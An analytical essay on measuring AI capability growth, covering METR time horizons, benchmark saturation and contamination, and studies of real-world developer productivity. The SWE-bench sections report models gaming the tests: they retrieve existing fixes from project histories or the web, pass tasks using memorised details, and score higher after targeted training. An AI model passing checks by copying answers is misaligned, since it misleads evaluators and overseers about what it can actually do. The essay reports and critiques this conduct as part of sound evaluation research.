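The new doubling time falls between that figure and the 2.9 months that TH1.1 gave for models since 2024. It supports the view that horizons have grown faster since 2023 or 2024 than before, but gives no reason to think growth sped up again in 2026. The recent pace of the Epoch Capabilities Index is consistent with this, since it corresponds to horizons doubling about every 4.3 months. This is only a rough check, because Epoch AI derived the conversion by comparing its index with METR's results.

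The estimate of "about a working week" is also less precise than GPT-5's few hours, because the human times for most of the longest tasks in TH1.1 were estimates, and the articles describe the new long tasks in the same way.

### How far a trend line goes in a few years

People often extend the trend to ask when models will complete tasks that take a person a working year, or about 2,000 hours. From 40 hours, that is a 50-fold increase:

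number of doublings = log2(2,000 / 40) = log2(50) ≈ 5.64

The date then depends on how long each doubling takes.

| Doubling time | Source of the figure | Growth in a year | Months from 40 to 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.9 months (89 days) | TH1.1, models since 2024 | 17x | 16.5 |
| 3.6 months | November 2026 update | 10x | 20.3 |
| 4.3 months (131 days) | TH1.1, models since 2023 | 7x | 24.3 |
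| 7 months | First paper, 2019 to 2025 | 3.3x | 39.5 |

METR has published all of these doubling times, and the longest gives a date almost two years later than the shortest. An error in the starting point matters less than the choice of doubling time. If the true horizon in November 2026 was 20 hours rather than 40, the date would be one doubling later, which is 3.6 months at the recent pace or 7 months at the older one. Kwa and colleagues made a similar point in 2025. Even if their horizons were ten times too long, the difference would be only 3.3 doublings, or less than two years at their rate.

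In the first paper, Kwa and colleagues calculated that a simple extension of the trend would reach one month of work, or 167 hours, between late 2028 and early 2031. If the latest measurements are roughly right, that estimate was too cautious. Starting from 40 hours in November 2026, task length would reach 167 hours in about 7 months at the recent pace or 14 months at the original one, in both cases before the end of 2028.

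The arithmetic assumes that growth stays exponential. Using data up to March 2025, METR found that an exponential curve fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would rise without limit by a particular date. METR did not try to fit an S-shaped curve, which eventually levels off, because the first half of such a curve looks exponential and small differences in the data would produce very different estimates of the ceiling. These data are therefore a poor basis for predicting a ceiling, but they can't rule one out either.

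### Whose hours they are

Every time horizon depends on how long people take to do the tasks. For the first paper, METR collected more than 800 attempts by people, totalling 2,529 hours. METR says these people had about five years of relevant experience on average, and that most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. In *Against the METR graph*, an essay in Transformer, Witkin objects that these people were a very small and biased sample of METR's own peers, and concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers.

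His objection is stronger against the horizons than against the growth rate. If METR's people took twice as long as they should have on every task, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would stay the same. The growth rate would be wrong only if the error were larger for long tasks than for short ones.

That could easily happen, because METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks in TH1.1 and relied on estimates for the other 26. If those estimates were twice as long as they should be, and so doubled the newest models' horizons, while the times for short tasks were right, one of the 5.9 doublings between GPT-4 and GPT-5 would not be real. The doubling time would then be 5.8 months instead of 4.9.

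Failed attempts could bias the estimates in the opposite direction. In the first paper, about half of the human attempts on the longer tasks succeeded (286 of 558), and METR uses only the times from successful attempts. If slower people are more likely to give up, the average leaves out the people who would have needed longest. Hard tasks would then look shorter than they are, and the models that can do them would be given shorter horizons.

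More measured human times would help, but collecting them takes a lot of work. The forum discussion *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* includes an estimate that even the incomplete human times for HCAST and RE-Bench took several researcher-years to collect. The 2,529 hours behind the first paper would cover only 63 attempts at a 40-hour task, and some of those would fail.

The people METR hires also start without knowing the project, so its horizons reflect how long a newly hired programmer or a freelancer would take. Kwa and colleagues tested the effect on a small set of fixes to METR's own software, and outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. Dividing Opus 4.5's 289 minutes by that range gives 16 to 58 minutes of a maintainer's time, and a 40-hour horizon would become two to eight hours. The gap may be smaller for week-long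 tasks, since a newcomer has time to learn the project, but nobody has measured that.

A company considering replacing an experienced employee with an agent should therefore expect less than the headline figure. The comparison is fairer with an employee who is new to the code.

### Is a longer task a harder one?

In *The latest AI scaling graph* (2025), Marcus praises METR's tasks and the care in its technical report but calls the premise flawed, because METR uses human time to represent difficulty. Time and difficulty can certainly differ. Typing out a long table takes a person much longer than spotting a subtle mistake in a proof, but the table may be far easier for a computer.

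METR defends using human time as the measure because it works in practice. The post announcing the first paper, METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), reports that the time experts need for a task strongly predicts whether a model will succeed at it. This supports the measure on METR's tasks, but doesn't show whether each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount.

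METR's curve assumes that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this with TH1.1's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems by fitting a more flexible curve, whose shape was determined by the AI systems' results. Difficulty rose in a nearly straight line over most of the range, but hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes. A model therefore needs much less improvement to extend its time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

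This could explain part of the acceleration in 2024. On TH1.1, GPT-4o, from May 2024, has a horizon of about 5 minutes. Lee gives o1, from December, a horizon of 40 minutes. That increase of three doublings in seven months covers most of the flat stretch, where a modest improvement in ability produces a large jump in the horizon.

The flat stretch can't explain the growth that came afterwards. In METR's January table, the horizon rose from 60 minutes with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to 320 minutes with Opus 4.5 in November, doubling every 3.7 months. Even if the March correction took the full 20% off Opus 4.5 and nothing off Sonnet, the doubling time would be 4.3 months. Both models are beyond the flat stretch, so this growth is better evidence of fast progress than the jump in 2024.

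Fithian recommends reading time horizons alongside diagnostic plots that show how well the time humans need for a task tracks its difficulty for AI, especially as benchmarks add longer tasks. METR had plenty of tasks in the range where the flat stretch appeared, but a similar irregularity above 16 hours would be much harder to detect.

### A constant chance of failure

Toby Ord, the Oxford philosopher mentioned earlier, has proposed a simple model of why longer tasks are harder. Suppose that for every minute of human work a task contains, an agent has the same small chance of making a mistake from which it can't recover. Its chance of success then halves each time the task gets longer by h, the 50% horizon:

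P(success) = 0.5^(t / h)

The 80% horizon is the value of t that makes this 0.8:

t = h × ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 ≈ 0.32h

The model is appealing because it needs only one number for each agent. Its estimates for long tasks differ greatly from METR's curve, as the figures for Opus 4.5 show.

| Task length | METR's logistic curve | Constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 27 minutes | 80% | 94% |
| 289 minutes | 50% | 50% |
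| 8 hours | 43% | 32% |
| 40 hours | 22% | 0.3% |

We can test the prediction of 0.32 against METR's results. In the first paper, the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon was about 0.2. For GPT-5 it was 0.18, based on METR's figures of 25 minutes and 2 hours 17 minutes, relayed by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*. For Opus 4.5 it was only 0.09. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at about 4 hours, so its ratio was at most 0.25.

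The exact ratios are uncertain, especially for Opus 4.5, but all of them are below 0.32, which means the models failed on short tasks more often than a constant failure rate would predict.

One likely reason is that the failure rate varies from task to task. For example, an agent might face equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar tasks, each kind with its own constant failure rate, and have a 50% horizon of 20 hours on the familiar ones and 1 hour on the unfamiliar ones. Its average success rate would then fall to 80% at 41 minutes and to 50% at 3 hours 14 minutes. The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon would be 0.21, close to what Kwa and colleagues found. GPT-5 always solved some two-hour tasks and never solved others, which also fits this explanation.

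Agents can also notice and repair their mistakes. Kwa and colleagues say horizons grew mainly because models became more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes. If an agent tests its work as it goes, its chance of success may not fall with every hour added to the task.

Ord's constant-rate model doesn't fit the whole collection of tasks, but it may still describe one kind of work well. The difference between his model and METR's curve matters to someone planning to use an agent for week-long jobs. Under METR's curve, an agent with a five-hour horizon will finish more than a fifth of them, while under Ord's model it will finish about one in 300.

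### Different tasks, different horizons

With so few long tasks, the choice of tasks can affect a model's result. The forum post *How to game the METR plot* counts only six tasks that take people two to four hours, most of them cybersecurity contests in which the player has to break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved none of the six. The post suggests that Anthropic may have been wary of teaching its models such skills at the time. It also argues that a developer could lengthen a model's horizon just by training it on such contests.

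METR keeps most of its tasks private and gives less weight to groups of similar tasks, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Nobody has shown that a developer has done this. Still, a model's horizon might rise by an hour or more because the model got better at one type of task.

To test the trend on other tasks, Kwa and colleagues applied the method to SWE-bench Verified, which includes human estimates of how long each software repair should take. Horizons on this benchmark also grew exponentially and doubled even faster. The researchers suggest that the estimates may be too short for the easier repairs, which would make the trend look steeper.

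They also scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the agent is working or whether resources are limited. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on messier and cleaner tasks. This comparison could only have detected a large difference in the trend. All the tasks were scored automatically, and none involved working with other people or agents, so even the messier ones were less messy than most jobs.

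In later work on other fields, METR found similar exponential growth but very different horizons. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude, so a model with a 40-hour horizon on software tasks could have a horizon of only a few minutes on another kind of work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that even within AI research, the company's agents in October completed only 46% of real tasks that would take a person two to four hours.

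## 2025 and 2026: hard benchmarks and how quickly they were used up

Like METR, other researchers were running out of hard tasks. They had designed several benchmarks to stay difficult for years, but by the end of 2026 the best models were near the maximum score on most of them.

| Benchmark | Task | Released | Best score at first | Latest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Repairing real software | 2023 | 1.96% | 80.9% on a cleaned-up version, early 2026 |
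| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | July 2025 | About 5% | 97.6%, September 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Grid puzzles | March 2025 | A few percent | 95.8%, November 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Games without instructions | March 2026 | Below 1% | 100%, November 2026 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in many fields | January 2025 | Below 10% | Still used to rank the best models |

Greater ability is only one possible reason for such fast gains. The models may have seen the answers in training, or their developers may have trained them on very similar tasks. Evaluators may also have corrected faulty questions, switched to a better harness or spent more on each attempt. Researchers have checked some of these explanations for each benchmark, and their findings differ.

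### SWE-bench

Programmers who share code on the website GitHub report bugs as "issues" and submit repairs as "pull requests", which often come with tests. SWE-bench turns these records into tasks, as OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* describes:

1. The benchmark's creators take an issue that programmers have already resolved in one of 12 open-source Python projects, along with the pull request that resolved it.
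2. They restore the code to its state before the repair.
3. They sort the tests into two groups. Some fail on the old code and pass on the repaired code, which shows that the bug is gone. Others pass on both, which shows that the repair broke nothing else.
4. The model gets the text of the issue and the old code, but not the tests.
5. The model's repair counts only if it passes every test in both groups.

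In the original study, the best model, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks. Some of the tasks were unfair, so in 2024 OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of them and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. The best score on this version reached 80.9% by early 2026, but had risen only six points in six months.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a review of the 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49 of those, the tests required details that the issue didn't mention. One test looks for a function called "get_annotation", so a working repair that uses any other name fails.

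In another 26, the tests covered work that wasn't in the issue. In one of these tasks, the issue is that a function for solving equations of the form x^n = a modulo p misses the solution x = 0 when a is a multiple of p. The original pull request also fixed two other bugs, and the tests check all three fixes, so a model that fixes only the bug in the issue will fail.

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 found difficult, but that is still 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark. A model that solved all the tasks except these would score 83.6%, so a score of 80.9% left little room to measure further improvement.

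Some models passed the flawed tasks anyway, including GPT-5.2, which solved 31 that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case, its reasoning included a parameter that was only added in a later version of the software, and the hidden tests required that parameter. The 31 tasks added 6.2 percentage points to its score, about as much as the six-month gain, though earlier models may have passed some of them too.

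OpenAI then had GPT-5 question one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about the tasks. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for at least some tasks. GPT-5 could see the answers while asking, so OpenAI used another model to check that it hadn't given too much away. The experiment is good evidence of contamination, but it doesn't show how many points contamination added to the models' scores.

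OpenAI stopped reporting scores on Verified in February 2026 and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the best models' scores on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An audit using AI agents found 200 of the tasks broken, and human engineers counted 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation less than five months after making it. The forum discussion *SWE-bench Pro is even worse* includes an independent audit of the whole set, which judged 15 to 24% of the tasks unsolvable.

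Some flaws make a task easier because the tests check too little and let incomplete repairs pass. The engineers named this as the most common problem in 9.4% of the benchmark. The remaining flawed tasks, about 25% of the benchmark, can make a correct repair fail. A model that solved everything except these would score around 75%. A model that scores higher may have guessed the missing details from the surrounding code, remembered them or looked them up.

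Cursor, a company that makes coding tools, tested how much looking up the answer affects scores. According to a summary of the study by Hyrax (2026), another software company, Claude Opus 4.8 retrieved the existing fix from the project's history or the web in 63% of the tasks it solved. When Cursor sealed the history and restricted internet access, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because models were copying fixes from project histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

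Retrieved repairs accounted for 63% of Opus 4.8's 87.1% score, or about 55 points, but the score fell only 14 points, to 73%, when the model could no longer retrieve them. It could apparently solve most of those tasks without retrieval, unless it remembered the repairs from training. In February, OpenAI had found memorization to be much rarer on Pro than on Verified, and no model had reproduced a complete repair. The 73% score is therefore hard to explain without a large improvement in ability, although passing the tests doesn't mean that a project's maintainers would accept the code.

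Models still score well below 100% on other coding benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, where agents work through a computer's command line, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 37.3% and GPT-6 Astra scored 57.9%, according to OpenAI figures reported by the technology news site TNW (2026).

### FrontierMath Tier 4

Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, has problems that can take specialists a long time to solve. Epoch AI does not publish them, and a program checks the final answers. Models can run code and search the web, since finding a useful paper is a legitimate part of solving a problem.

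| Date | Model | Score | Problem set |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Best model at launch | About 5% | Original |
| Late 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 13% | Original |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | Original |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.0% | Corrected |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | Corrected |

The jump in scores between March and July is partly due to a change in the test. In June 2026, Epoch AI published a corrected set that fixed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and left 43 problems in Tier 4. The errors may have lowered the earlier scores. Separating the effect of the corrections from improvement in the models would require running the same model on both sets.

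The jump also looks large because it crosses the middle of the scale, where a given gain in ability raises the score most. In the item response formula, the gap between a model's ability and a test's difficulty is proportional to the logarithm of the model's odds of success. That logarithm rose by 2.1 from March to July, when the score rose 45 points, and by another 2.1 from July to September, when the score rose only 15. The estimate for July to September is very rough, because a single problem changes the score by more than two points.

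Luck also affects scores on such a small test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved six problems in each of two runs, but eight different problems across both.

The most serious doubt about these scores concerned money. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, and it has the problems and solutions for 28 of the 48 problems that Tier 4 contained before the correction. Epoch AI keeps the other 20 to itself. If OpenAI's models owed their scores to that access, they should do better on the 28 than on the 20. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* makes the comparison, along with one for Tiers 1–3, where OpenAI has all 290 problems and Epoch AI withholds only the solutions to 53 of them:

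| GPT-5.4 Pro's score | Problems whose solutions OpenAI has | Problems whose solutions Epoch AI withholds |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |
| Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |

Neither difference is statistically significant, and the Tier 4 difference is the opposite of what would be expected if the suspicion were correct. Five of the eight problems GPT-5 Pro solved were also among those withheld.

Two later results make leaked problems an even less likely explanation. Astra's score of 97.6% means it missed about one problem. If Epoch AI still withholds a similar share of the problems, Astra must have solved nearly all of the withheld ones too. Claude Fable 5 scored 87.8% on the corrected set, even though Anthropic has no access to the problems. That score comes from OpenAI's table, as reproduced by the software company Vellum.

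Developers may still have trained their models heavily on similar mathematics. That would make the score a poor guide to performance in other subjects, but a model that can solve unpublished research-level problems after such training has learned a good deal of mathematics.

### ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-2 uses the same kind of grid puzzle as the first version, but with harder rules. Several rules may apply at once, or a rule may depend on the context. People with no training can still solve the puzzles.

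According to ARC Prize, the best commercial model in late 2025 was Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 37.6% at $2.20 per puzzle. A system built around Gemini 3 Pro, which drafted, checked and revised its answers, scored 54% at about $30 per puzzle. The revision process and extra spending probably helped at that stage, though the two results come from different models. Six months later, models scored far higher without a special system. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Claude Fable 5 at 89.2% in June 2026 and GPT-6.2 at 95.8% in November.

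By then, ARC Prize had found a sign of targeted training. A Gemini 3 model used the benchmark's own numbering for the grid colours, although that numbering wasn't in its instructions. Since the scored puzzles are private, the model had probably seen the public ones. Nobody knows how many points that familiarity added to its score.

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with turn-based games that come without instructions. A player has to explore to work out the rules and the goal, then plan a way to win. ARC Prize set a baseline by testing about 500 members of the public and taking the median number of actions among those who completed each level. The score compares a model's number of actions with that baseline, so a model that wins by trying everything scores poorly.

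People can solve all of the games, but OpenAI estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

When GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, ARC Prize published two very different scores for it. Both came from the same private games, but ARC Prize had used two harnesses. With the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write down for itself. The Provider Adapter also preserves its hidden reasoning from one move to the next, and it condenses the history when it gets too long. These are some of the results in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, with the cost of each full run:

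| Astra's reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,166) | 98.0% ($21,298) |
| Medium | 38.6% ($48,090) | 98.4% ($19,285) |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) |
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) |

The headline scores are 62.7% for Standard and 99.9% for the Provider Adapter. More spending can't explain the difference, because the Provider Adapter was cheaper at every setting. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that it beat the best Standard result by 34 points even with reasoning turned off.

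The harness, too, is only part of the explanation. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports the same kind of change for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, whose score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when it could keep its reasoning and condense its history. Sol still scored far below Astra.

News reports, including one by TNW, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. When both models used that harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in two months, which is the better measure of the pace of progress.

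The higher score is more relevant to what users can get from Astra. OpenAI trains its models to use their earlier reasoning and sells them with that feature on. Without it, Sol had to work out the game again after every move, and a person in that position would play badly too. ARC Prize defends the Standard harness because it treats every company's model alike, and because a human-level general AI should, in ARC Prize's view, be able to manage with it.

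Harnesses tailored to the games can also make a system look more general than it is. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* includes a harness that the foundation deliberately built with as much human intelligence as it could. It scored 95.3% on the public games in April 2026, when the leading models on their own scored below 1%. A general-purpose harness with memory and code tools scored only 5.2% the following month. The official scores are more convincing because they come from private games that developers haven't seen, although developers could still have practiced on similar ones.

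By November, ARC Prize listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. The harness isn't named in the list, but the GPT-6 score matches the result from the Provider Adapter harness, so the newer scores probably come from that harness too. The benchmark still separates weaker models from stronger ones. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3.

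ARC Prize had expected models to keep needing many more actions than people, even in games the models could win. With the Provider Adapter and the maximum setting, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize called this a major milestone but not proof of human-level general AI, because the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most real situations.

### Humanity's Last Exam

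The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released Humanity's Last Exam in January 2025. It has about 2,500 questions from specialists in more than a hundred subjects, with short answers that are easy to score. The organisers kept only questions that the leading models of the time had failed, which is one reason the first scores were low.

The benchmark has lasted longer than ARC-AGI-3, probably in part because it covers many subjects. Many questions depend on an obscure fact, and long reasoning helps little on these questions, as o1's small gain in biology suggested.

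Some of the exam's apparent difficulty may also come from mistakes in its answer key. In 2025, FutureHouse, a research laboratory, checked the chemistry and biology questions and estimated that published research contradicts about 29% of their answers.

In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* still compared the best models on HLE-Diamond, a version of Humanity's Last Exam. Claude Fable 5.2 came first and GPT-6.2 Astra second.

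### Mathematics without an answer key

New problems avoid many of these difficulties, because no model can have seen their solutions. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. The contest's graders marked Google's proofs. Former medallists marked OpenAI's, which is a weaker check because OpenAI chose the graders.

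Epoch AI has a separate collection of open research problems, which have no known solutions, unlike olympiad problems, which a talented student can solve in a few hours. GPT-5.4 Pro was the first model to solve one, a question about hypergraphs, which are networks whose links can join more than two points. Will Brian, the mathematician who contributed the problem, confirmed the solution, according to AI Paper Delta's *Epoch confirms GPT5.4 Pro solved a frontier math open problem*. Three other models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, then solved it too, so the result did not depend on one company's training.

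OpenAI also credits GPT-5.6 Sol with solving the famous cycle double cover conjecture. The conjecture is that if no single link's removal would disconnect part of a network, then the network has a set of loops that together use every link exactly twice. A single success like this is little evidence of how often a model fails or how much the company spent on failed attempts.

Epoch AI's set of open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős is meant to help with that by giving each model a fixed budget. A success rate on a list chosen in advance is better evidence than a company's selection of its best results.

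In October 2026, OpenAI published the largest such selection so far, 722 mathematics manuscripts by a model it had not released. Many include proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors. Even with a Lean proof, the computer confirms only that the conclusion follows from the definitions in the file, so a mathematician still has to check that those definitions match the original problem and decide whether the result is new or interesting.

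## 2025 and 2026: how far test scores carry over to real work

A program can pass every automatic check and still be of little use. It may solve the wrong problem, or take a person longer to review than to write by hand. Researchers have to study people doing their own jobs to find out whether high scores carry over to useful work.

### A trial with experienced developers

METR ran a randomized trial in early 2025, which Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) describe in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen developers listed 246 tasks, such as bug fixes and new features, from open-source projects they already knew well. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, most developers chose the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

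The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, but they took 19% longer when they could use it. Afterwards, they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. The size of the slowdown is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

Simple arithmetic shows how a capable model can slow someone down. Suppose a task takes a person T minutes, the model succeeds with probability p, and writing the request and checking the result takes c minutes. If the person does the whole task by hand whenever the model fails, the average time is:

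c + (1 − p) × T

Using the model saves time only if asking it and checking its work takes less time than its success rate multiplied by the time the developer would need without it. With a 50% success rate on a one-hour task, asking and checking must take less than 30 minutes. METR's participants were hard to help because they knew their projects well and could finish tasks quickly, which left less time to save. They also knew the projects' unwritten standards, so they had more to check.

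The developers' mistaken beliefs matter beyond this trial because surveys are the cheapest way to measure the effect of AI. Joel Becker of METR discussed the gap at a 2025 event covered by AI Engineer, which organizes conferences for programmers. He accepted in principle that the developers may have been taking time to learn the tools and would benefit later, but he doubted that this explained the whole gap. An audience member pointed out that people are especially bad at remembering how long a task took, even when their general sense of being productive agrees with other measurements.

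### The follow-up and its missing tasks

METR began a larger study later in 2025 and reported on it the following February. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that newer models probably do speed developers up, but that the trial's design no longer gives a reliable estimate of how much.

In the raw data, developers returning from the first trial were 18% faster with AI, with an interval from 38% faster to 9% slower. New recruits were 4% faster, with an interval from 15% faster to 9% slower. Each result on its own is consistent with AI having no effect.

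The main problem was that some developers refused to join the study or withheld certain tasks because they did not want to risk having to work without AI. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take an hour without AI, and AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the rest. The true saving is 25%. If the developer withholds four of the five tasks that AI helps with, the study includes one task that takes 30 minutes with AI and five that take an hour, so the measured saving is only 8%.

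Many developers had also started running several agents at once. An agent might take 90 minutes to finish a task that needs only 15 minutes of the developer's time, and the developer can work on something else for the rest. A study that times each task from start to finish would miss most of that benefit.

METR therefore thinks the true speed-up was larger than the raw data suggest. That seems right, and the refusals are also evidence that developers had come to value the tools. But developers also valued them in the first trial, when the tools slowed them down. The follow-up is a good reason not to apply the 19% slowdown to current models, but it can't support any particular figure in its place.

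### Repairs that pass the tests but not the review

SWE-bench only requires code to pass tests, but a project's maintainers also care whether it is readable, fits with the rest of the project and avoids causing problems elsewhere. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 AI-written repairs. They would have rejected about half of those that passed the tests.

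This estimate corrects for how strict the maintainers were as reviewers. METR also had them review human-written repairs that the projects had already accepted, and they approved only 68% of those. METR divides the approval rate for AI repairs by this human rate, so a 34% approval rate, for example, would count as 50%.

The finding implies that a model scoring 80% on the benchmark would produce repairs good enough to use as they are about 40% of the time. But the models got only one attempt, while human contributors whose code is rejected usually get comments and a chance to revise it. Models given the same chance would probably do better. The models tested also dated from 2024 and 2025. The study is therefore stronger evidence that test scores overstate the quality of finished work than that the models couldn't do better.

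The maintainers' approval rate rose over successive models, but about 10 percentage points a year more slowly than the benchmark score. Because there were so few reviewers and projects, this is only weak evidence that usefulness was improving more slowly than test performance.

### What OpenAI's researchers ask agents to do

OpenAI has much more data on real work because its researchers use coding agents all day. In November 2026, OpenAI reported how often the agents completed research tasks on their own:

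| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Neither the lengths nor the outcomes come from a controlled test. In September, OpenAI explained the method behind an earlier version of these figures:

1. A researcher gives an agent a task in the course of normal work.
2. An AI classifier, itself an agent, looks for evidence of whether the task succeeded.
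3. OpenAI groups the tasks by an estimate of how long they would take a person.
4. It leaves out tasks whose outcome is uncertain, and its chart of the trend omits any point with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

Leaving out uncertain outcomes can change the result a lot. If 100 sessions include 40 clear successes, 40 clear failures and 20 unclear cases, the success rate reported from the 80 clear cases is 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. The classifier can also make mistakes, especially on work whose flaws show up weeks later.

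The September figures counted a task as successful even if the researcher had stepped in to help. Over the previous six months, researchers had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful 4-to-8-hour tasks. The November figures are for tasks that agents completed on their own, so the two sets don't form a single trend.

Success also varies widely with the kind of work. The table combines figures from OpenAI, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Some categories are broader than others and may overlap.

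| Kind of work | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for running and serving models | 25% |

These differences make the trend harder to interpret, because the overall success rate can rise even if the models don't improve. For example, if researchers used agents only for monitoring and for serving code, the overall rate would be 36% when monitoring made up 20% of requests and 57% when it made up 60%.

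OpenAI acknowledges that changes in what researchers delegate may explain part of the increase. The September report lends this some support, because it found that technical help and monitoring, both of which agents do well, were among the uses that had grown most since January. But researchers were also delegating longer and more ambitious work. If they gave the agents vaguer or harder tasks of the same estimated length, the figures would understate the improvement. OpenAI has not published enough detail to tell which effect was larger.

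The rates also leave out much of a researcher's job. OpenAI's September report sorts agent use by Epoch AI's task list, which divides AI research into deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. High-level planning made up only a tiny share of what the agents wrote. The 46% success rate therefore applies only to the tasks researchers chose to hand over, not to all their work.

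### Naam's comparison with the benchmarks

The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks such data discredit the well-known charts of task length. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, he estimates the length of real tasks that agents complete 80% of the time and compares it with the 80% horizon implied by the models' benchmark scores.

| Company | 80% horizon on real tasks | Ratio of inferred to real horizon | Inferred horizon |
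|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | About 16 minutes | 33 | About 8.8 hours |
| Google | About 9 minutes | 41 | About 6.2 hours |

The last column is calculated from the other two. Naam estimated the horizons from the models' ECI scores, counting every five points as one doubling; METR did not measure them. METR's 80% horizon for Claude Mythos Preview was about 4 hours, so 8.8 hours is a little more than one doubling beyond it. An error in that extrapolation could explain a factor of two, but hardly a factor of 33.

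Naam already adjusts OpenAI's results upwards, since some requests are ambiguous or impossible and the agents' tools sometimes break. He says that different assumptions don't change his overall conclusions. The adjustment is reasonable, but an 80% horizon is very sensitive to it. If 10% of requests are impossible, an overall success rate of 80% requires success on 89% of the possible ones, which means odds of 8 to 1 instead of 4 to 1. With the slope implied by OpenAI's October figures, removing the impossible requests would make the 80% horizon nearly three times as long, but would lengthen the 50% horizon by only about 40%. If more than 20% of requests were impossible, even a perfect agent would have no 80% horizon.

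Even so, impossible requests can't explain the whole gap. With the inferred horizon of 8.8 hours, agents should complete at least 80% of tasks that take a person 4 to 8 hours, but they completed 35%. Impossible requests could account for that difference only if they made up more than half of all requests of that length.

A difference in whose hours the two measures count better explains much of the gap. METR times newcomers to a project, who took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers in its small test. If OpenAI's estimates refer to researchers who know the company's code, a fair comparison would divide the benchmark horizon by a similar factor. That would shrink a 33-fold gap to between about 2-fold and 7-fold. Naam says the discrepancy could be as large as tenfold, but stresses that his gap is larger still. OpenAI refers only to the time "a human" would take when describing its method, so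 the size of this correction is a guess.

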